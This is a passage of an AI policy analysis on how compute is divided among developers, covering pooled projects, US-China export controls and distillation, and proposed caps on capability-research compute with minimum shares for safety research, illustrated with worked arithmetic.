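The square root overstates the speed of very small developers. It gives a developer with 1% of the compute a tenth of the speed of one with all of it, even if 1% isn't enough for a single informative experiment. Suppose each developer must spend some compute on a base model before it can experiment. If this takes 10% of the field's total, a single project has 90% left for research and each of four equal developers has 15%. The break-even value of s then rises from one third to 48%. If the base model takes 20%, each of the four has 5% left, and they only match the single project's speed even with full sharing. At 25%, they have no compute left for research.

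Training time may also set a minimum project size. Again assuming 25% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁸ operations would take 468 days for a developer with a million H100s and 117 days for a pooled project with four million. The smaller developer could complete the run, but its methods would be more than a year out of date by the end.

Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, base the Oxford proposal for pooling on these fixed costs. Unlike serving a model, training it costs the same however many people use it. They cite projections that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028, and the leading cluster $20.6 billion in 2028. A country with a fifth of that budget could not fund a frontier model. They also think Meta had struggled to reach the frontier, despite having plenty of compute, partly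 because it had too few leading researchers. Dividing development among many projects can therefore spread talent too thinly, as well as chips.

The size of the minimum depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Whitfill and Wu's second model treats this as a multiplier on the number of useful experiments. If researchers can extrapolate from experiments a thousandth of the frontier's size, the same compute can run a thousand times as many. In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers were unsure to what extent many small experiments could replace large ones, and some new algorithms work at large scale but not at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the most important improvements grew with scale also suggests that small experiments may not fully replace large ones. If the minimum rises with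 the frontier, a share that is large enough in a rule's first year may be too small in its third.

### Linking distant sites

Holders of small amounts of compute could reach the minimum together by training one model across several sites. Abecassis and colleagues' plan would need something like this to use European hardware for the largest runs. It lists a German supercomputer with 24,000 chips and five planned sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. Separate experiments are easy to spread over such sites, since each can run in one place. Splitting a single training run is harder because the chips must regularly combine their updates to the model.

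Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each site must send two bytes per parameter to the others. Sending these two terabytes takes 160 seconds over a link of 100 gigabits a second. If a training step takes ten seconds and the sites synchronise after every step, training takes 17 times as long as it would without the delay. If each site instead trains its own copy of the model for 500 steps before they combine the changes, the delay adds only about 3% to the training time. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the same number of operations may produce a worse model. If small holders synchronise too rarely, this loss could outweigh the benefit of the extra chips.

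In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues for a joint frontier project of the United States and its allies. Belfield assumes that progress will keep requiring enormous training runs in a few places. By 2030, a run might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and five gigawatts of power. Belfield says the proposal would be much less compelling if distributed training advanced, or if it proved difficult to bring that much electricity to one place.

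Even with distributed training, the holders would need an agreement. They would have to choose a model, keep to a common timetable and decide what happens if one of them leaves halfway through. In the method described above, each site has a full copy of the model. This protects the smaller partners from losing access, but one careless partner could let a thief copy the model they all share.

### Whether governments should merge projects

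Belfield claims that an allied project would be safer, more legitimate and more secure than leaving frontier development to large technology companies or separate national projects. It would begin with a pilot and later absorb other projects, and partners would join partly to get access to advanced chips. Abecassis and colleagues instead want to combine countries that are mostly too small to compete alone, which would add a frontier developer rather than merge existing ones. Pooling can therefore reduce or increase the number of serious competitors, depending on whether it merges the leaders or smaller holders of compute.

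Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more sceptical. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do roughly any intellectual task a person can. The note accepts that combining Western compute would speed up development, but says factors such as bureaucracy and less innovation could cancel the gain. It also warns that China might respond by centralising its own efforts.

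The earlier formula gives the share of compute a merged project could waste on bureaucracy before it lost its speed advantage. If four equal developers share nothing, merging them doubles the speed of the frontier, and the merged project would have to waste three quarters of its compute to cancel that gain. If s is 20%, wasting 36% would cancel the gain. If s is one third, any waste makes the merged project slower than the separate developers. Forethought doesn't estimate the waste, but large organisations can easily lose a third of their resources to bad decisions, so the speed argument for merging is weak unless developers are very secretive.

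Governments may well want AI projects to be secretive. A single project would give attackers fewer security systems to target, and it could get more help from the state. But it would also be a more valuable target, and Forethought thinks a government could require strong security at several companies instead. If those measures also stop the companies from learning from one another, s falls, and keeping several projects slows progress more. Measures that prevent the theft of finished models but let researchers publish their methods would slow it less.

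Forethought's main objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. If competing projects disappeared, fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to the public. It would also probably work closely with the government, which would make it easier for a small group to seize permanent control. Rules could require the project to give others access, but its leaders might ignore those rules once they had enough power. Defenders of a single project can reply that several companies might end up just as powerful, or that one might pull so far ahead that the others could no longer restrain it. Forethought considers it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but its best guess is that it would be bad.

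This disagreement is mostly about the end state, and someone worried about dictatorship might accept a slower frontier to avoid it.

Some people expect a single project to emerge anyway because training is expensive. Abecassis and colleagues think high fixed costs and cheap copies push AI towards a natural monopoly, a market that one supplier can serve most cheaply. Forethought replies that rising costs point to fewer projects, but not necessarily to only one. If AI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition may also produce enough innovation to justify paying for training twice, and antitrust law discourages mergers.

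Some arrangements fall between one project and many. Forethought suggests that a central project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then give several private companies access to near-state-of-the-art models to adapt and sell. Another option would require the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best model. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers how best to design a project run by several governments, though most of the series is unfinished and Forethought doesn't plan to continue it.

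Sharing the initial training would greatly reduce the problem of minimum size. In the earlier example, four developers each spent 20% of the field's compute on a base model, which left each with 5% for its own research, and they could at best match a single project. If they trained one base model together and split the remaining 80%, each would have 20% for its own research, and the break-even value of s would fall from 100% back to one third. They would have to trust whoever trained the base model, and they might all inherit its flaws, but they could still disagree about what to try next.

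## Unequal shares between countries and the catching-up of followers

Rival countries are unlikely to train a base model together, but developers in one can still learn from the other's models and research. American controls on chip exports come closest to a real test of very unequal national shares of compute. Since October 2022, the controls have made it much harder for Chinese developers to get the best AI chips, yet those developers have stayed fairly close to the frontier. Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14.

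### Why export controls are a poor experiment

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because researchers can't compare China with a similar country that could buy chips freely, as none exists. American officials singled out China because it was the closest rival, so comparing it with countries they left alone wouldn't help much.

Chinese developers have found several ways round the export controls. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China, and American chips will supply about two thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that are normally used for gaming and design and fall just under the limits. Smugglers bring in other chips, in one case after replacing the Nvidia labels with those of an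 invented brand. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, cites criminal charges against a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others for diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

Renting chips abroad has been the largest channel. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia, where they had rented about 300 servers. They carried their training data in suitcases, 15 hard drives in each, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. American rules did not cover such rentals until November 2026.

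Chips made in China add less. Anthropic cites an analysis that found Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. But newspapers reported the American controls on high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei's AI chips need, six months before they took effect, and Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* notes that this let the company build a stockpile. The restriction has therefore been much tighter in some months than in others.

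Chinese developers also have less money. Chan told a committee of the House of Representatives that their shortage of compute was due to limited capital as well as export controls. In 2024, private investment in AI was $109.1 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to Stanford University figures in The Independent's *China rapidly closing gap in race to human-level AI, report says*. Even without the controls, Chinese developers would probably have had much less compute than American ones.

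Some effects of the controls are easier to see. After Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the country began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%. The Stanford researchers also found that the training compute of the ten largest Chinese language models had grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold elsewhere. In November 2026, Reuters reported that a shortage of advanced chips had led Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, to delay its releases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

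The gap between countries' best models may understate how much export controls hold back a country's AI industry. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. A developer with few chips can use most of them to train one impressive model, but that leaves fewer for serving customers and running the experiments needed for its next model.

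### How a sixteenfold advantage becomes a seven-month lead

The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese developers rent abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, reported the estimate in December 2026. Based on how capability has grown with compute in the past, the IFP expects this advantage alone to put the American developers about 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured.

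Each further step in capability takes a multiple of the previous compute, so it is natural to count in doublings. Sixteen is four doublings, which makes each doubling of the compute ratio R worth 13/4, or 3.25 months:

lead from compute alone = 3.25 × log₂ R

The 6.5 months gained from distillation are then equivalent to two doublings of compute. This agrees with 80,000 Hours, which compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

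The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column is the number of months that all forms of catching up together would have to explain. (Illustrative arithmetic, using the formula above.)

| Assumption changed | Lead from compute alone | Actual lead | Left for catching up to explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 7 | 6 |
| Compute ratio of 10 | 10.8 | 7 | 3.8 |
| Compute ratio of 5 | 7.5 | 7 | 0.5 |
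| Each doubling worth 6 months | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| Two extra months for unreleased models | 13 | 9 | 4 |
| Shortest lead Epoch AI measured | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Longest lead Epoch AI measured | 13 | 14 | −1 |

The result depends heavily on the compute ratio. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) uses a ratio of ten, partly because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The AI Futures Project puts total US compute at five times China's. At a ratio of five, compute alone would explain almost the entire lead, leaving almost nothing for distillation to explain. The ratio between leading developers is probably better to use, since national totals include many chips that aren't used for frontier research. But 80,000 Hours applies the figure of 16 to the two countries, so published accounts of the estimate differ on what it measures.

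The time lead from each doubling of compute is just as uncertain. In Gan's scenario, where compute doubles every six months, a developer with a sixteenth of the compute could fall up to 24 months behind. For that 16-fold gap to equal only 13 months, the frontier's effective compute, which counts better methods as if they were extra chips, would have to grow about 13-fold a year, much faster than compute itself has grown. A follower would stay 13 months behind only if it got the better methods as soon as the leader did. The 13 months may therefore already include some spillover, and an isolated follower would be further behind.

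ChinaTalk adds two months to the measured lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It also says that all forms of copying together are probably worth more than 6.5 months. But adding 6.5 months to a nine-month lead gives 15.5, so its estimate that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without copying looks too low on its own assumptions.

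The seven-month figure depends on how researchers measure the gap. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes the time since the frontier reached the follower's present level from the time the follower will need to reach the present frontier. Published figures normally use the first measure. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's capabilities index when it came out in December 2025, about seven and a half months after OpenAI's o3 passed that score in April.

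Since new models appear at irregular intervals, such gaps can jump with a single release. Converting scores into months adds uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have been four months, or 8 points, behind closed ones. But at the frontier's average pace since September 2024, which Epoch AI reports as 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months.

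Other measures of the gap differ. The UK's AI Security Institute found leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in mid-2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The Next Web (2026) reported a gap of 2.7%, citing Stanford's latest index. The best American model was rated 1,503 on the Arena leaderboard and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower rating. This percentage means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary.

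The compute ratio reflects differences in spending as well as the export controls, so none of this isolates the effect of the controls. The AI Futures Project tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, which in 2025 spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones. Without the controls, the same budget would have bought about 60% more compute. By the formula, that accounts for 2.2 months of the lead, or about one month after distillation has closed half the gap. The true effect is probably larger, because Chinese companies can't buy some chips at any price and a shortage may discourage investors. Still, much of the lead that people attribute to export controls may come from American companies' higher spending.

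### How followers catch up

Distillation originally meant training a small model on the probabilities that a larger one assigns to every possible output. Customers of a rival's model normally see only the finished answers, so a follower has to train on those.

Followers save compute by skipping the search for solutions that work. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to teach its model to solve hard programming problems. The model tries many solutions, automatic tests reject most of them, and training reinforces the ones that worked. The developer spends compute on every attempt, including the failures, while a follower can ask the finished model for solutions and train on those. This shortcut has become more valuable, since American developers now spend more than half their compute on techniques related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to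 Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Chinese developers have collected a great deal of such data. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic later reported more than 180 million exchanges from five Chinese companies in five months. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much they helped. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert judged the impact of the campaigns in the first report to be very mixed.

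DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples of output from its reasoning model R1. R1 scored 97.3% on a mathematics test and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with almost as many active parameters as R1 scored 94.3% and 62.1%. The smallest one scored 83.9% in mathematics but only 33.8% on the science questions, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A narrow skill thus transfers to a small model much better than broad knowledge does.

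Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation can reduce the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of tasks, but probably not tenfold. The IFP's estimate of a factor of four is consistent with this, but both estimates draw on the R1 experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent.

**Published methods.** Knowing that an approach works can save a follower years of trying others. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. Seven months after the release of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team came fairly close to matching it, scoring about 80% compared with AlphaFold's 90%. But even a follower that learned every secret on the day of a release would need about three months for a new training run, and the leader would move on in that time.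 The leader can also adopt whatever the follower publishes.

Developers buy specialised datasets and training environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. ChinaTalk says that leading developers pay a premium for the newest ones, and that sellers often sell the same material to more buyers at much lower prices a few months later. A follower that waits can buy the same material for less and spend the savings on something else.

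A follower that stole a model's weights could match that model at once, but it would still lag in the ability to build the next one. Employees who change jobs also take knowledge with them, but this may help the leader more than the follower. Epoch AI puts the pay of junior researchers at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and at $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

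American developers have begun to defend themselves against distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect suspicious requests. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers are collecting 90% to 99% less data, although it expects them to find ways round its defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through proxies abroad, and some also sell their customers' prompts and Claude's answers as training data. Coding is particularly hard to protect because customers must see which files the model edits and which tests it runs, and followers can check for themselves whether the code works.

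A successful defence against distillation would hurt some followers more than others. Interconnected explains that independent Chinese developers turn to distillation because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business.

If the defences hold, they will also test the IFP's estimate, which implies that the lead should grow towards 13 months. Tom's Hardware reported in late November 2026 that the lead could reach nine months. But the United States had restricted foreign rentals at about the same time, so a wider lead would not show whether the defences or the restrictions had caused it.

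### What happens when the leader slows down

If followers depend on the leader, taking compute from the leader slows them as well. Suppose the leader reaches a milestone at time T_L and the follower, working alone, would reach it at T₀. If copying closes a fraction s of the time between them, the follower's actual date is

T_F = s × T_L + (1 − s) × T₀

This is an average of the leader's date, T_L, and the follower's own date, T₀, with weight s on the leader's, so a one-month delay to the leader delays the follower by s months. In the IFP's figures, T_L is month 0, T₀ is month 13 and s is one half, so the follower arrives at month 6.5.

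The table shows what happens if the leader permanently loses part of its compute, nobody else receives it, and both sides' holdings otherwise grow as before. All figures are in months. (Illustrative arithmetic, at 3.25 months per doubling.)

| Compute the leader keeps | Leader's delay | Follower's delay | Remaining lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Half | 3.3 | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| A quarter | 6.5 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
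| An eighth | 9.8 | 4.9 | 1.6 |
| A sixteenth | 13 | 6.5 | 0 |

The leader can lose half its compute and still keep three quarters of its lead. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restricting American developers' compute would erase a sizable part of their lead, but probably not all of it.

The result assumes that copying always closes the same fraction of the gap. Distillation might instead work like a fourfold increase in the follower's chips, however far ahead the leader is. The follower then wouldn't slow down with the leader, and it would catch up once the leader had lost three quarters of its compute. It couldn't get ahead by copying, because it would have nothing better to copy. Both assumptions fit today's figures, and we would need to see the leader slow down to know which is right.

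A rule might also give the follower the compute that the leader loses. The leader starts with 16 units of compute and the follower with one. If each received 8.5 instead, the leader would reach the milestone three months later and the follower three and a half months sooner, so both would arrive in month 3. The frontier would then be three months behind its path under the 16-to-1 division. The delay would be shorter, or the frontier would even move ahead of that path, if the two kept making different discoveries and learned from each other.

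The effect is different if American developers keep training on schedule but release every model six months later. With s at one half, the formula puts Chinese developers three months behind their previous schedule. The American lead then shrinks by three months in released models but grows by three months in models already built. ChinaTalk suggests that Chinese developers could lose about six months, which would leave the lead in released models roughly unchanged.

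### Whether scarcity makes developers more inventive

Followers might also catch up because they have less compute. The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when one input becomes more expensive relative to others, inventors look for ways to use less of it, which economists call induced innovation. If this applies to AI, export controls could push Chinese developers to find methods that use less compute and eventually make up for their shortage of chips.

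DeepSeek is the usual example of a follower catching up. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, introduced several ways to make models cheaper to train and run. R1 followed a month later and performed comparably to o1 at roughly 4% of the price to customers. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and, more speculatively, that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵.

Scarcity can't explain all of this tenfold saving. OpenAI had revealed o1 four months earlier, so DeepSeek knew that long step-by-step reasoning worked before it finished its own version. According to Rhodium Group, DeepSeek called its limited access to chips a significant impediment. Rhodium adds that other developers would adopt DeepSeek's methods and use them to build bigger models, not to cut their compute budgets.

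The theory of induced innovation is also better at predicting what people will try to invent than how much they will invent. Suppose a new method would cut compute costs by a fifth. A developer that spends $1 billion on compute would save $200 million, and one that spends $250 million would save $50 million. If the research would cost both the same, the richer developer has more reason to do it. But a developer that can't buy more chips at any price may value each hour of compute it saves at far more than the market rate.

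In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anson Ho agrees that a shortage of compute encourages developers to gamble on ideas that could save a lot of it, whereas a developer with much larger training runs loses more when a gamble fails. But Ho doubts that poorer developers innovate faster overall. Richer developers can test more ideas, check whether they work at large scale, and pay more for researchers. Modern transformer-based language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI and Google. Ho concedes that these discoveries may not have required much compute, which makes them weaker evidence that having more compute speeds up innovation.

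Copying may affect inventiveness more than scarcity does. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* describes a meeting at which ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned the company's AI lab from distilling other companies' models. According to the Chinese outlet LatePost, he said that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make overtaking difficult. The Information gave another reason, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House.

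Chip scarcity has probably made some Chinese models cheaper, but there is little evidence that it has produced more progress overall. Frontier developers with far more chips can also adopt the cheaper methods and benefit from them.

### How large a lead is enough

Anthropic argues in *2028* that the United States and its allies should act now to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and powerful AI could remove that limit. Armed forces could also put a new capability into use within weeks. Anthropic's example is its own Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

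Anthropic also expects that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. It thinks a large lead would help the United States persuade China to cooperate on safety.

The paper describes two versions of 2028. In the first, American officials have stopped most smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and their lead is growing, and China doesn't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030. In the second, officials have left these channels open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Chinese companies sell them cheaply around the world, which gives Beijing influence over the countries that rely on them. Anthropic would gain commercially from the first outcome, though this doesn't make its argument wrong.

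The IFP's figures make the lower end of that range plausible. Ending distillation would raise the lead to about 13 months. If Chinese developers also lost two thirds of their compute because they could no longer use American chips, the ratio would rise to 48 and the lead to about 18 months. A 24-month lead would require a ratio of about 170. Anthropic also expects the lead to grow because developers with more compute will run more AI researchers and so discover better methods sooner.

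Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that supporters of a wide lead don't say when it would be wide enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Qian asked people in Washington how large that lead should be, and nobody had a clear answer. China's strengths in other areas also add to American anxiety, though many of them matter little to frontier AI. Qian therefore fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against slowing down.

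The formula for the follower's date supports Qian's answer. With distillation, the lead is 6.5 months, and each month of delay to American developers shortens it by half a month. Without distillation, the lead is 13 months, and each month of delay shortens it by a full month. Chinese developers catch up after a delay of 13 months in both cases. Blocking distillation would therefore widen the lead, but it would not let the United States delay any longer before China overtook it.

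It would still give Americans more time to prepare. If a new model could attack power stations, engineers would have 13 months instead of 6.5 to secure them before a Chinese developer had a similar model. Anthropic makes a stronger case for it as a way to gain this time than as a condition for slowing down. But the extra time would last only as long as Chinese developers, working alone, remained 13 months behind. If losing access to American models pushed them to build better research programmes of their own, T₀ would fall, and the United States would have less room to slow down than it has now.

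## Dividing compute between research, customers and safety

A government that wants more time to prepare for powerful AI can let each developer keep all its chips and limit the fraction used to make models more capable.

A ceiling on the share of compute used for capability research can slow the frontier even where the division of compute among developers makes no difference. Suppose four developers hold four million chips in total, and each uses 66% of its chips for this research. Together they use 2.64 million chips for research, whether they hold equal stocks or one of them holds 3.4 million. A 15% ceiling cuts that total to 600,000 in both cases. Even the developer with 3.4 million chips could then use only 510,000 for research, fewer than the 660,000 that each of the four equal developers would use without the ceiling.

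Trade can't reverse a ceiling on research compute the way it can reverse a division of compute among developers. If one developer buys chips from another, the ceiling still applies to those chips, so the sale moves research between companies without increasing the total. The exception is a sale to a buyer that the rule doesn't cover.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing AI research that AI systems do themselves. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggested several ways to pace this research. The most detailed would require each frontier company to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research.

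The customer minimum lets companies keep earning money while they slow AI development. A customer minimum of 100% would amount to a pause, which the AI Futures Project regards as a stopgap until officials can set up something better. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to non-profit organisations. Auditors with the same access as a senior employee would check the shares of compute going to customers and safety.

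The safety minimum would start at about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies in effect spent all of it on capability. Officials would adjust the publication rules until the work was mostly useful for safety, then raise the minimum to 25%. The Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin once AI can fully automate software engineering, but its forecasters disagree about whether to begin sooner. Their median dates for that milestone range from 2027 to 2030. Gan's capability scale also starts at that milestone.

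### Audited accounts and a ceiling on capability research

The Project's next proposal came in November. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would first have companies publish how they use their compute, with an independent auditor to verify the figures. The companies would then move compute out of capability research. An invented company illustrates the change:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
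|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other service to customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The capability share, which is the sum of the first two rows, falls from 66% to 20%. This proposal allows more capability research than the August proposal and, unlike it, sets no minimum for safety. A company could put nearly all the freed compute into serving customers.

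To produce the accounts, a company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how many chip-hours it used, and whether the results went into training. It would convert different chips to a common unit, then sort the jobs using AI classifiers and human reviewers. The proposal's website (Dean and Larsen, 2026) suggests publishing a report every two weeks. Each report would estimate its own error rate and describe perhaps 30 projects drawn at random from those the company had classified as not advancing capability.

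In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every way of pacing AI development needs verified accounts of how companies use their compute. A company could break a ban on certain models, or a rule about monitoring them, on chips that nobody inspects. Auditors therefore have to check that the company uses its visible chips as it claims and that it has no hidden ones.

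Lifland also explains why a rule should cover experiments as well as large training runs. If officials delayed only the runs, researchers would keep finding better methods. The next permitted run could use all of them at once and produce a sudden jump in capability, and other developers might steal the methods in the meantime. A ceiling on all capability research would also slow the discovery of methods.

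### How long the delay would last

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% ceiling from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (very rapid progress driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. They think this is probably not enough to prevent AI from escaping human control, and would use the year to negotiate something more durable.

The bounded-delay formula gives a similar answer. A cut from 66% to 15% divides research compute by 4.4. Compute that doubles every six months grows by that factor in 12.8 months, so the delay can never exceed about 13 months. With the 20% share in the example, the limit would be about ten months. The August proposal leaves 5% for capability research, which would give a limit of 22 months if the share also started at 66%.

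If a developer with a 66% share would cover Gan's capability scale in 18 months, a 15% ceiling from the start of the scale would make it 9.3 months late. A ceiling imposed earlier would bring the delay closer to 13 months. If compute doubled only once a year, the limit would be nearly 26 months. (These figures, and the other calculations below that use the formula, are illustrative arithmetic with a research elasticity of one half.)

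Since a fixed share causes only a bounded delay, officials who wanted a permanently lower rate of progress would have to keep reducing the share or cap research compute. If the company's total compute doubled every six months, halving the share every six months would keep research compute constant. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* tests its link between compute and capability on models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In both, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

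*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* (2026) favours limits on companies' internal research compute over taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres or six-month pauses. Its first restriction is a hard cap on total research compute. If this cap were fixed at 15% of a developer's initial compute, the developer would reach the last milestone in month 66, compared with month 27 if research always received 15% of its compute.

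### When safety research is worth most

Moving compute to safety research could reduce danger without delaying anything. Gan modelled this choice in November 2026 for a single developer that begins with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In each month it is

danger = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

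Here h is the danger of operating a model at the present level of capability, and k is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers from then on. Half of the usual learning about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5% to 20% therefore makes learning only 50% faster.

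The table compares plans that take the extra safety compute from customers. Capability research keeps its 50%, so every milestone is reached on time. Under each of the three plans, customers lose 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 58% |
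| 25.8% for the first 30% of the capability scale, then 5% | 52% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by the halfway point | 51% |

Early safety research does more good in the model because its findings protect against all the later danger. It also takes less away from customers, since the developer starts with fewer chips and weaker models. By this reasoning, officials would probably do better to require a larger share of compute for safety at first and a smaller share later than to keep the minimum at 25% throughout.

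Gan also asks whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. Taking it from research delays every milestone, which gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models. In the baseline case, taking it from customers would sacrifice less if they could immediately use all the chips that research no longer needed at the end. Once capability research takes more than 64% of compute, research becomes the better source. According to figures Gan takes from Anthropic's stock-market registration statement, at least 73% of the company's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. Those uses include serving free users, so the research share could still be below 64%.

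The percentages in the table are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. The Project's worked example puts the risk at 75% at full speed and about 40% under a regime of strict risk assessments. Gan treats the drop to 40% as the result of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan therefore assumes that safety research works well. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead, the most detailed plan still lowers it to 14%, so the case for spending early doesn't depend on the 75% figure.

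### Trading delay against risk

Gan studies whether a regulator can keep two promises in the same 18-month scenario. The first is that the combined danger from three companies won't exceed about 5% a month. The second is that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. This limit is based on the AI Futures Project's estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped.

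Without any progress in safety research, operating the final model would by itself be 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Safety research must therefore halve the danger almost six times. With all compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is about 17 months of the 30 allowed for development. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes, no allocation rule can meet both the danger ceiling and the 30-month limit.

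Gan finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research. It then follows the original path a year late with an eighth of its compute, like the late starter earlier, and uses the rest for safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. Over five years, they lose 13% of their services. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed value, 7.5 months of safety research at the start would be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

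Minimum shares of compute make the delay predictable, but their effect on risk is uncertain. In Gan's version, capability research gets 7.7% of compute and safety research gets 25%, and the last milestone arrives 12 months late regardless of how productive safety research is. If safety research is useless, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer spends longer operating dangerous models without learning how to control them. Under ten assumptions more favourable to safety research, the chance falls by 15 to 71 points.

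Under a ceiling on risk, the delay instead depends on how productive safety research is. If it were half as productive as assumed, keeping to the ceiling would delay development by 25 months, and by 52 months if it were a quarter as productive. Rivals could overtake the developer long before then. A regulator that knows little about safety research can therefore limit the delay fairly reliably, but not the danger. Gan's model leaves out how rivals respond and assumes that the developer obeys the rule.

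### How companies could get round the shares

Safety research can make models more capable. For example, better methods for getting a model to follow instructions make it more useful. The AI Futures Project would require companies to publish their safety research. A company that counted capability research toward its safety minimum would then pay for all the compute but share the benefit with its competitors. Even so, the Project assumes that the 25% of compute set aside for safety would help capability as much as another 5% spent on it directly. That would double the effective research share from 5% to 10% and reduce the limit on the delay from 22 months to 16.

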